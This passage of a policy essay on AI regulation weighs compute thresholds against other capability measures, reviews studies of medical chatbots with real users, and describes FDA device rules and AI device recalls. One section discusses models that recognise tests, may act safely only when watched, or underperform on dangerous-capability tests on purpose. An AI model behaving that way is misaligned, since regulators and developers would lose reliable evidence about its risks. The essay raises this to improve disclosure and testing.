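Legislators can prevent that by setting a separate compute threshold for modifications. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which was vetoed, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a large model only if the fine-tuning passed its own compute threshold and cost more than $10 million. The EU has a similar rule, which requires a modification to take more than a third of the original compute.

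Sacks's complaint and Kaplan's disclosure can both be right about the same compute threshold. More companies can afford to cross it as chips get cheaper, and better training methods let developers build dangerous models without crossing it. If nobody updates the threshold, it will in time cover more companies that pose little risk and miss more dangerous models.

### AB 1's second test

AB 1 combines a lower compute threshold with a spending threshold. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on 7 December 2026 to replace much of SB 53. *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the bill (2026), reports that it lowers the threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 FLOP. Some duties would apply to everyone who trains such a model. The strongest would apply only to large frontier developers, which spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development (Bauer-Kahan,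 *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026).

The bill would require more than disclosure:

- developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before release and before internal use;
- they would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk;
- evaluators assigned by the state would work inside the large companies;
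- the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders.

The spending test partly addresses Sacks's objection. A start-up that paid $14 million for one run above 10^25 would have some duties under AB 1, but would not have a state evaluator in its office unless its yearly spending on frontier research passed $100 million. The test also fits the law's purpose better than SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, because a company can spend heavily on dangerous research long before it has many customers.

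California legislators added a $100 million revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to an early California Assembly committee analysis. A later Assembly analysis shows that they raised it to $500 million in response to opposition. They also excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and deleted a provision that let the attorney general adjust a definition by regulation. AB 1 would undo some of these changes, and *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) notes that it would bring more companies under the state's rules.

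The bill is still narrower than the state's own rhetoric. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) called for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". AB 1 applies only to companies that train the most advanced models, so the maker of the triage classifier would still have no obligations under it.

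### How many models and companies

The numbers of models start from CSIS's May 2026 count. The numbers of companies in the table are rougher, based on the assumption that most companies able to train at this scale have more than one such model and on Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. The figure for SB 27 comes from Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), which reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories.

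| Line | Models, roughly | Companies, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP: SB 53, New York, FRONTIER Act | 3, or a few more if Mythos and Fable are above it | 2 or 3 |
| 10^25 FLOP: the EU, Anthropic's draft, AB 1's lower tier | 18 | 8 to 12 |
| 10^25 FLOP and $100 million a year in research: AB 1's upper tier | Slightly fewer than 18 | 7 to 10 |
| 10^25 FLOP and $1 billion a year in research: SB 27 | Most of the 18 | 5 |

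The counts could be too high or too low. Kaplan's remark suggests that outsiders overestimated the training compute of some Claude models, while the counts may omit unreleased models. New models since May will have raised the totals. Still, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 probably adds fewer than a dozen companies for now, few enough for a regulator to supervise.

### Other ways to measure a model

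If compute is a poor stand-in for capability, a law could use a metric that tracks capability more closely. The table compares the main candidates by when a company would know the result, how well a regulator could measure it, and whether outsiders could check it.

| Measure | When known | Ease of measurement | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Fairly good once the law settles what to count | Partial, mainly through data centres |
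| Pretraining loss | During pretraining, with forecasts earlier | Good within one company, poor between companies | Need access to the raw model |
| Benchmark index | After training | Good within one version of the index | Easy after release |
| Dangerous-capability tests | After training | Experts disagree about methods | Need access and rare expertise |
| Distance behind the leading model | After training, if rivals' results are known | Depends on the underlying measure | Hard while rivals keep models secret |
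| Designation by a regulator | When the regulator decides | Needs judgement in each case | Easy if the regulator publishes its reasons |

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed **pretraining loss** as a shared measure that companies could use to limit how fast they advance. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, a group that tests AI models, who called it "directionally much better than just compute". The researcher's reason was that much of the recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently, which loss reflects and a count of operations does not.

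*Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Kaplan, who agrees that loss tracks what a model can do much more closely than a count of operations does. But he raises three objections to basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect most of the gains from reinforcement learning. A company can make its loss look worse without making the finished model weaker. And a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous path.

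Pachocki and Kaplan were discussing voluntary limits, but the first two objections also apply to a legal trigger for test disclosure. A law would have a further problem because each company measures loss with its own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. A regulator would have to choose a standard body of text, keep it secret so nobody trains on it, and test the raw models itself.

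**Benchmark indices** combine a model's results on many tests into one score. They would catch both o3 and GPT-4.5, and outsiders can repeat the tests on any released model. Kaplan thinks companies can manipulate these scores too, though doing so would cost more than manipulating a model's loss.

The score is less reliable than it looks. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154, with a range of uncertainty from about 151.5 to 158.4, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the model crossed a legal line set at 155. Some of the underlying tests also contain many mistakes. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its first three tiers, and Epoch AI rescaled the scores to allow for it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that the group also changed the statistical model behind the index on 4 November 2026. Such an improvement is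 good science, but it could move a company across a legal line overnight unless the law named a fixed version of the index.

*General capability and capabilities generally*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that test scores can support the claim that one model is probably better than another, but not that it is, say, 50% better. This is a good reason not to make duties rise in proportion to a score. It is less of a problem for a simple threshold, which only has to put models in order. It is harder to tell whether a model with a high general score is also the one that knows most about pathogens.

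**Dangerous-capability tests** address that question directly. A model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon should be covered however much compute it took to train. But the results come only after training, and someone must first decide which models to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan's warning about companies that would rather not know whether their models are dangerous also applies, unless something other than the test results triggers the duty to test.

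A threshold based on **distance behind the leading model** wouldn't go out of date. A law might cover every model within a year of the best one, or every model whose score is close to the highest. This would keep the group of covered companies small, as Sacks wants. But a model doesn't become safer because a better one appears. If last year's frontier model could help someone attack a power grid, it probably still can, unless the grid's defences have improved. A company also might not know whether it was covered, because its rivals keep their best models secret for months.

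**Designation** lets a regulator use all of this evidence together. The EU can already do this for models below its threshold, but small developers can't predict when it will. A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, instead lists six criteria for size, including more than 500 employees in AI work, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, and training above 10^26 FLOP. A commission could adjust the compute figure by regulation, and a separate requirement concerns the capability of the company's systems. These criteria are harder to escape by training more efficiently, since a company that kept its compute low might still meet those for staff or spending.

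### Compute as a first filter

Training compute is easiest to defend when it is used only as a first filter, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend. It is known early, because a developer has to reserve chips and plan a budget months before a large run ends. A benchmark score would arrive too late for rules on weight theft or internal use.

Errors also matter less in a first filter than in a final decision. If crossing 10^25 FLOP meant only that a company had to notify a regulator and run a standard set of tests, wrongly including a harmless model would impose a fairly small burden. The regulator could then use the test results to decide which developers owe outside evaluation or stronger security. AB 1 has two stages, but the second depends on spending instead of test results, so a company that spent $90 million a year on a very dangerous model would avoid the strongest duties. Adding a capability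 test as another way into the upper tier would fix that.

The compute threshold would still miss efficient small models, so a regulator needs some way to notice them and the power to designate them. It must also be possible to lower the threshold as efficiency improves. The FRONTIER Act would not let the federal regulator do this, and California can lower its threshold only by passing a new bill each time.

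## Do tests of a model predict what happens when it is used?

Compute can at best identify which models to test. If those tests also predicted how much harm a model does in a hospital or a personnel office, a disclosure law could apply only to developers. Otherwise, somebody has to test each important use as well. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have compared chatbots' medical knowledge with the decisions people make after talking to them.

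### Chatbots alone and with people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that people might face at home and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions each scenario suggested. Three groups of participants discussed a scenario with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used their usual sources, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

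When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and named relevant conditions more often.

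Some of the loss happened because people left out details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and across all conversations the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time. The bigger loss came when people chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation, a third of which were right, and the ones people picked were hardly more likely to be right. The models' advice was also inconsistent. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

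The usual tests would not have predicted this. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions when the people using them scored below 20% in the scenarios. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and how well they named conditions in each scenario was unrelated to how well the real participants did.

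Testing the models alone would have revealed part of the problem, which makes the result weaker evidence against model tests. The level of care matters most to a patient's safety, and the models working alone were mediocre at choosing it, with a score of 56.3%. A developer could have given fair warning by publishing that figure, without recruiting any participants. Developers had been reporting exam scores, which measure something else, and this was part of the problem. The participants were also acting out a written scenario, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse.

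### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are now old. They expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but did not know whether real users would benefit.

Newer models have not always done better, even when tested on their own. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each, and found no overall improvement from older to newer models. The best, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 did best of three models on patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three sometimes advised less urgent care than the patient needed and made major safety errors, particularly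 in acute cases.

Some alarming figures for newer products come partly from how researchers measured them. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, understated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) traced that figure to four case descriptions, each in 16 variants. The prompt had required the model to answer with a letter from A to D and forbidden it to ask questions.

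Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the basic version of each case. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

| How the case reached the model, and how it answered | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt, answer by letter | 17% |
| Patient-style message, answer by letter | 21% |
| Patient-style message, answer in free text | 50% |

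Every free-text error was advice to see someone the same day, which the scoring scale counted as too slow. In a separate experiment with a single asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended emergency care in 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, but did so in all 25 runs when it could write freely. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. A published error rate therefore means little unless the developer also publishes the prompt and the scoring rule.

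None of these three studies had members of the public make decisions, so they can't show whether the gap Bean and colleagues found has closed. They do show that models from 2026 can still understate an emergency even when no human user is involved.

### The same model with different instructions

The strongest evidence that a company can narrow the gap comes from Google. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom checker, all running on the same model. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four had instructions to ask for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among participants who later reported what a clinician had told them, these four versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one.

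The participants had real symptoms, which makes the study more realistic than one with scripts. But the researchers scored the software's list of five possible diagnoses, not what people did next, where Bean and colleagues found the larger loss. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was also old by the time the study ended in April 2026.

A few sentences of instruction can also change how newer models behave. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues gave three models four scripted patients who play down their symptoms (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*). One patient writes that he has been throwing up and suspects food poisoning, and reveals only later that he has diabetes and skipped his insulin. In 9 of 12 runs, the model offered home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask about urgent symptoms first,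 this happened in none of the 12.

Early advice isn't always dangerous, and without the instruction the models still corrected a patient's unsafe plan eight out of nine times once the patient had stated it. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medicines at the start. The experiment shows that instructions matter, but four cases with one run of each are too few to establish how much.

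The same thing happens outside medicine, and few experts expected the result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investments, public policy and sharing money. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. With its normal instructions, the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. When the researchers changed only its instructions to make it more flattering, the difference grew to 59 points.

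The normal chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Someone reading the transcripts would expect it to push people towards extremes, and 82.3% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted that it would. The more flattering version brought people together less, but it did not drive them further apart than people who had no chatbot.

Testing the model alone was still useful here. People's choices moved less towards each other on decisions where the chatbot's first reply was more one-sided, so the test could help identify where the advice worked worst, even though most experts misjudged its overall effect. In some settings, a conversation may not change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. They preferred advice from GPT-5.5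 to advice from another person, but neither changed how much they gave.

Changing these instructions requires no training, so a start-up that rewrites them for its chatbot adds nothing to the model's training compute. Neither a compute threshold nor the EU's rule on modified models would apply to the change. If only the model's developer has disclosure duties, nobody has to report the effect of a change that can matter as much as the choice of model.

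### What hospitals and employers can test

Testing a chatbot with real people costs less than you might expect. Bean and colleagues paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. The doctors' time, the recruitment platform and the software would add a good deal, but a hospital group or a small medical software company could run a similar test. The tests by Hua and colleagues needed only paid access to the models, a few scripts, and people able to judge the answers.

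The last item can be difficult. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues used a language model to rewrite 60 cases in the words of a patient, a physician found that eight of the rewrites had changed the facts or the urgency. Hospitals have physicians who can spot such changes. An employer buying a hiring tool has an easier job in one respect, because it can submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the rankings.

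Deployers can also find out how their own staff respond to a system's mistakes, which a developer can't easily learn from the model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a test of this kind with 46 physicians and 736 paired decisions. When inviting the physicians, the researchers did not tell them that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall but led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined earlier studies and found that clinicians working with a model did not always do better than the model alone. It recommends trials in real clinical work.

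Even researchers often test less than they could. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* reviewed 27 studies of how DeepSeek's models perform in medicine, of which six assessed fairness and one assessed factuality. A busy hospital is unlikely to be more thorough unless a law or contract specifies what it must check.

Rare faults are a harder problem. If a fault appears in a share p of conversations, the chance that n independent test conversations all miss it is:

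(1 − p)^n

Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n. A hospital that runs 300 test conversations and sees no dangerous answer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. At 10,000 conversations a year, that allows for up to about 100 dangerous answers. Ruling out a fault that occurs more than once in 100,000 conversations would take about 300,000 tests. A fault that appears only after some unusual phrase might never show up in testing.

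Developers are much better placed to look for such faults, and for dangerous information a model can provide. They can train a copy of the model to stop refusing requests and see what information it gives, examine its internal activity, and run millions of automated conversations. A hospital that rents a model normally sees only its answers. This is the best argument against relying on tests of use alone. Even if a hundred hospitals carefully tested the same model for triage, none would learn that it can help someone attack a power grid.

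The hospital may not know which model it has tested. One of the three models that Hua and colleagues used was OpenAI's "chat-latest", a name that points to whichever version the company currently offers. An assistant that passes a hospital's test in July could therefore be running on a different version in August.

An update can change important behaviour while the headline score barely changes. *PSEBench* (2026) tests how models sort reports of patient safety events. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 scored 97.0% and 97.8% on complete reports, but 7.8% and 66.5% on uncertain ones, which a model should pass to a person. A hospital that saw only the scores for complete reports would have missed this improvement, and would also have missed a decline.

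### Models that recognise a test

Recent models more often show signs of detecting that they are being tested, as OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the developer's test results may not show how it behaves in use.

A model's ability to recognise tests most weakens disclosures that it behaved well. A company might report that it looked for deception, sabotage or attempts to escape control and found very little. If the model recognised the tests, it could be safe, or it could behave safely only when it thinks somebody is checking. California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide summaries of this kind of assessment.

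If a model writes a working cyberattack during a test, it is capable of writing one, whether or not it recognised the test. A low score on a dangerous-capability test is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, because it could in principle do badly on purpose, though testers can make that harder by training it on similar tasks first. The hospital triage classifier from the earlier examples can't recognise a test, so this problem gives no reason to doubt its error rate.

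A developer could make its disclosure more useful by reporting how often the model seemed to recognise a test and whether its behaviour changed when it did. Records of ordinary use would also help, because a real patient's question is less likely to look like a test. Hospitals and employers hold many of these records. They may not be able to find a hidden fault through testing, but the developer could use their reports of odd behaviour to decide where to look.

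### Who can act on the results

A test result is useful only to someone who can act on it. The table shows what each kind of result is useful for and how much of it a company could safely publish.

| Result | Who can act on it | What they can do | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of a finished system, overall and for particular groups | Hospital, employer or other buyer | Choose another product, or have staff check the cases it often gets wrong | Nearly everything, without personal data |
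| Effect of instructions, tools and updates | Company building on the model | Change the instructions and test again | Most of it |
| Ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks | Developer and regulator | Add safeguards, protect the weights or delay release | The conclusion and general method, without the successful prompts or technical steps |
| Deception or evasion of monitoring | Developer, regulator and other developers | Monitor the model more closely or restrict its use | The findings, while keeping some test questions secret so that models can't train on them |

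Patients are not in the table because they may benefit less from disclosure than its supporters hope. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people received different information about the risks of using chatbots for health questions. The warnings made them trust the chatbots less, especially when the risks concerned health. But people became no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, and those who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust without gaining that confidence. A specific error rate might help more than a warning, particularly for someone choosing between two symptom checkers. But a hospital's purchasing department will usually make better use of an error rate than a patient with an urgent symptom such as chest pain.

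Buyers also need results for their own kind of use. GPT-5.5 came first of three in the study of patients' breathing questions. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), where experts compared answers to clinicians' questions, it came last of four on accuracy, behind the specialised tool OpenEvidence and models from Anthropic and Google. Both results may be right, but a company that advertised only the first could mislead a hospital looking for a tool for its doctors.

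The difference between the two audiences is a strong reason for two sets of duties. The model's developer should test for dangerous abilities, because one good set of tests can serve every customer and few others could run it. Whoever builds the finished system should test for errors in use. For example, the maker of a triage assistant should test it once with people like its intended users, and each hospital could then run a smaller check on its own patients. The maker would need to repeat its tests when the underlying model or the instructions change substantially.

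Breda and colleagues cite an estimate that up to one in five questions to conversational AI concerns medical knowledge, yet most of those chatbots are not sold as medical products. Neither the frontier laws nor the EU's high-risk list would have required the experiment that Bean and colleagues ran. A legislature could close that gap by basing the requirement on actual use. If a developer's records show that very large numbers of people ask its chatbot about their symptoms, the developer would have to test the chatbot with such people and publish how often they choose the wrong care.

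## How medical devices are regulated: by intended use

Since 1976, American law has matched the rules for a medical device to the risk it poses. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts from a device's intended use, the purpose its maker claims for it, and does not consider the computing power behind it. Medical device regulation is therefore a good example of how impact-based scope works after decades of practice, including for AI.

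### Three classes of device

A scalpel's intended use is to cut tissue, and its maker can narrow that on the label to cutting the cornea. According to the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*, a device's class depends on such claims and on the risk to the patient or user. The agency has sorted about 1,700 types of device into three classes. Sarata (2023), in *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, a guide written for Congress, gives an example of each:

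- Class I, the lowest risk, includes elastic bandages. Makers must follow general controls, such as registering with the FDA and labelling the product properly.
- Class II includes stethoscopes. Makers must also follow special controls for that type of device, such as a performance standard or a patient registry.
- Class III, the highest risk, includes silicone breast implants. Makers must follow the general controls and get the FDA's approval before sale.

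About 74% of Class I devices need no application to the FDA before they go on sale. Device law covers bandages, for example, but requires very little of their makers. This partly answers the complaint that impact-based rules burden trivial products with paperwork.

The FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification* explains that new types of device start in Class III whatever their risk, and the maker has to make the case for moving them to a lower class. The EU's list of high-risk AI uses has the opposite default, so a use that nobody has listed isn't covered by the rules. The American default better answers the objection that legislators can't foresee every use, but it helps only if the product counts as a medical device.

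### Three routes to market

Most Class II devices go through a **510(k)** notification. The maker chooses a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that the new one is substantially equivalent to it. Both must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker needs data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and doesn't raise different safety questions. The maker files at least 90 days before sale. If the FDA agrees, the new device joins the predicate's class and can serve as a predicate itself.

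The evidence for a 510(k) often includes no clinical trial. A new device can be many small changes removed from the last one tested on patients, and a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled can still serve as a predicate. Sarata recounts that in 2011 the Institute of Medicine concluded that devices on this route were not thoroughly evaluated for safety and effectiveness.

The **De Novo** route is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. The maker proposes a class and explains which controls would make the device reasonably safe and effective. If the FDA grants the request, later products can use the device as a predicate.

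**Premarket approval** is for Class III devices. The FDA judges the device without comparing it to an older one. It reviews laboratory and clinical studies, inspects the factory, and usually asks an outside panel of experts to review a first-of-a-kind device. The agency generally has 180 days to decide, but reviews can take longer.

| Route | What the maker must show | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
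| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a device already on sale | A summary of the safety and effectiveness information, or a promise to send that information to anyone who asks |
| De Novo | That general or special controls are enough for a new type of device | A summary of the evidence behind the decision |
| Premarket approval | Valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective | A summary of the evidence, favourable and unfavourable |

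The last of these summaries goes well beyond what any frontier AI law requires. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness (SSED) Template* requires it to give a balanced account of the studies, list the harms patients suffered during them, and state whether the maker analysed results by sex, age or race. The company can supply a draft, but the final document is the FDA's own. In California, a frontier developer summarises its own risk assessments.

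The other two routes give the public less. A company that promises to share information on request, instead of providing a summary, has 30 days to answer each request, according to the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k) Statement*, so nothing appears until someone asks. De Novo summaries often come late. FDA Law Blog's *Long Time Passing* (2024) found that the FDA had posted only 28 of the 101 summaries due for devices it authorised between the start of 2022 and August 2024. Some had been missing for more than two years. The complaint came from lawyers for device makers. Although industry often treats disclosure as a burden, these companies wanted more of it because they had to guess what evidence the FDA would want from them.

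### One classifier, three labels

An international group of regulators, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), has a finer scale for medical software. It crosses the seriousness of the patient's condition with the weight that the software's output carries in the decision. The FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* gives the grid, in which category IV has the highest impact:

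| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives the next step in care | Output informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

The grid is a recommendation, and the three FDA classes still determine what American law requires. IMDRF (2025) has since published a longer method, in which makers describe their software in detail before estimating its risks. The older grid still shows most clearly how much a label matters.

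A hypothetical classifier scores photographs of moles. Its maker could sell it in three ways.

**Wellness.** A phone app turns the score into a "skin care rating" and reminds people to wear sunscreen. If the maker never mentions cancer, the FDA would probably treat the app as a low-risk wellness product and not review it. The grid doesn't apply, because the app isn't a medical device.

For **triage**, a skin clinic uses the score to decide which patients a doctor sees first. If melanoma counts as a critical condition, this use falls in category III. The maker would need either a predicate device that also sorts images or a De Novo request. Its tests should measure how often a melanoma ends up at the back of the queue and how much longer that patient waits.

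**Diagnosis.** The software tells a doctor whether the mole is melanoma, so it falls in category IV. The triage version can't serve as the predicate because its intended use is different. The maker would have to find another predicate or use one of the other two routes. It should also compare the software's answers with biopsy results.

The training compute is the same in all three cases, so a compute threshold would treat them the same. Classifying them by intended use mostly gives sensible answers, since a wrong diagnosis does more damage than a wrong place in a queue. The exception is the wellness app, because someone with a melanoma who gets an excellent rating may decide not to see a doctor, and nobody is required to find out how often that happens.

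### Updates agreed in advance

A maker normally needs a new 510(k) if a change to its device could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that improved its software in such ways every month would have to file again before the FDA had finished reviewing the last application.

A device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application to the FDA. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it covers without applying again. According to Ropes & Gray (2024), the agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. The current version dates from August 2025. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects.

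A plan for the triage version of the mole classifier might let the maker retrain the software every three months on new photographs. The maker would test each update on the same 5,000 images and could release it only if it still caught at least 95% of melanomas, both overall and for each range of skin tones. The maker would need a new application to extend the software to children or to claim that it diagnoses cancer.

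These plans weaken the argument that AI changes too fast for regulators to approve each version, so they should regulate companies instead of products. The plans work because the maker knows what the software is for and can choose a test in advance. A frontier developer can't write an equivalent plan for abilities it doesn't expect. A company that uses another developer's frontier model in its medical product could follow a plan only if that developer let it keep a fixed version or test each new version before adopting it.

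A maker can alter an approved Class III (high-risk) device through a supplement to its approval, and many supplements need no new clinical data. Sarata notes that some observers worry a device can change repeatedly this way without anyone testing the specific changes on patients. The newer change control plan carries the same risk if its tests are weak.

### Evidence and recalls

By September 2026 the FDA had listed 1,614 AI-enabled devices, up from two in 1995. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that 1,553 of these, about 96%, reached the market through 510(k), which compares a device with an older product. Another 40 came through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Three quarters of the listed devices are for radiology. The FDA describes the list as incomplete.

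These totals are evidence against the claim that impact-based rules would stop companies from selling AI. The FDA authorised 335 of the devices in 2025 alone. But the totals give little information about how well anyone tested the devices.

Windecker, Baj and colleagues read the public records of all 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024 (*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 2025). They found a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%). For another 24% they found a statement that no such study had been done, and for the remaining 20% they found neither. Only 12 devices had a randomised trial.

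Even where a study existed, the public record left out much of what a hospital would want to know:

| Information | Share of the 505 devices with a clinical study |
|---|---|
| Design of the study | 49% |
| Sensitivity: the share of real cases the device catches | 36% |
| Specificity: the share of healthy patients it correctly clears | 35% |
| Information on men and women separately | 29% |
| Information by age group | 23% |

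These gaps don't prove that makers failed to run the tests, because the FDA may have seen results that never reached its website. But a hospital choosing a product still can't tell from most of these records whether a tool works as well on elderly patients as on younger ones. Disclosure rules for high-impact systems should list the figures a summary must contain, because a general duty to summarise evidently isn't enough.

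Recalls give some idea of whether the missing studies matter. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records and found that 60 of them had 182 recalls between them. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate that earlier research had reported for 510(k) devices in general. Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, medical specialty and clearance period, and found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

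The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers, although they come from public databases. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a better reason for caution. It re-examines the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had studied. Makers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but much of the gap disappeared after adjusting for other differences. For a typical radiology device with no safety reports against it, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The plausible ranges were 1.6% to 16.8% and 1.2% to 12.7%, so the true difference could easily be zero.

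Hardware made a much larger difference. Makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment but only 2.1% of those that were software alone, so some of these recalls may have had nothing to do with AI. Some recalls also involve faults likely to kill someone, while others involve faults unlikely to hurt anyone. A recall happens only after somebody notices the fault, which is more likely with a popular product. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices studied but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Popularity might help explain this, though Lee and colleagues suspect pressure from investors to launch quickly.

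The recall evidence therefore modestly supports people who want makers of high-impact systems to test them on patients before sale. It may be more useful to know that the most commonly reported problem with recalled devices concerned use, such as staff not using the software as its maker expected. Ren and colleagues found such reports for 12 of the 43 recalled devices. A test of the model alone would miss most such problems, just as exam scores did not predict how well people would do with chatbots in Bean and colleagues' experiment.

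### The Epic sepsis model

Some influential hospital software never went through any of the three routes. Hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis prediction tool, which missed two thirds of cases, without a premarket review by the FDA. The tool came with the record system they were already buying from Epic.

Researchers usually grade such tools by AUC, the chance that the tool gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. A perfect tool has an AUC of 1, and guessing has an AUC of 0.5. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's tool on patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63, well below the figures Epic had reported. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in tests elsewhere, so the tool did worse than guessing in at least one of them.

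The case supports covering every high-impact system, because the tool's first version was a regression formula far below any compute threshold. It also shows a risk of impact-based rules, since a law can cover hospital software in general and still leave out a tool that hospitals use on thousands of patients.

Epic released a second version in November 2022 and trains it on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. Its AUC was much better, between 0.82 and 0.92, but most of its alerts were still likely to be wrong.

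These two results are compatible because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have it, and that a tool catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. It raises 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so about 70% of its alerts are false. A company that published only the AUC would leave out this figure, which matters most to a nurse who has to answer the alerts. Performance also differed considerably between the four systems, and the researchers advise each hospital to run its own check.

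### Software that claims no medical use

Congress removed some software from FDA regulation in 2016. Decision-support software for clinicians can fall outside the definition of a device if the clinicians can check the basis for its recommendations themselves, but software that analyses medical images can't qualify. In January 2026 the FDA reissued its guidance on which decision-support software counts as a device, along with its guidance on wellness products.

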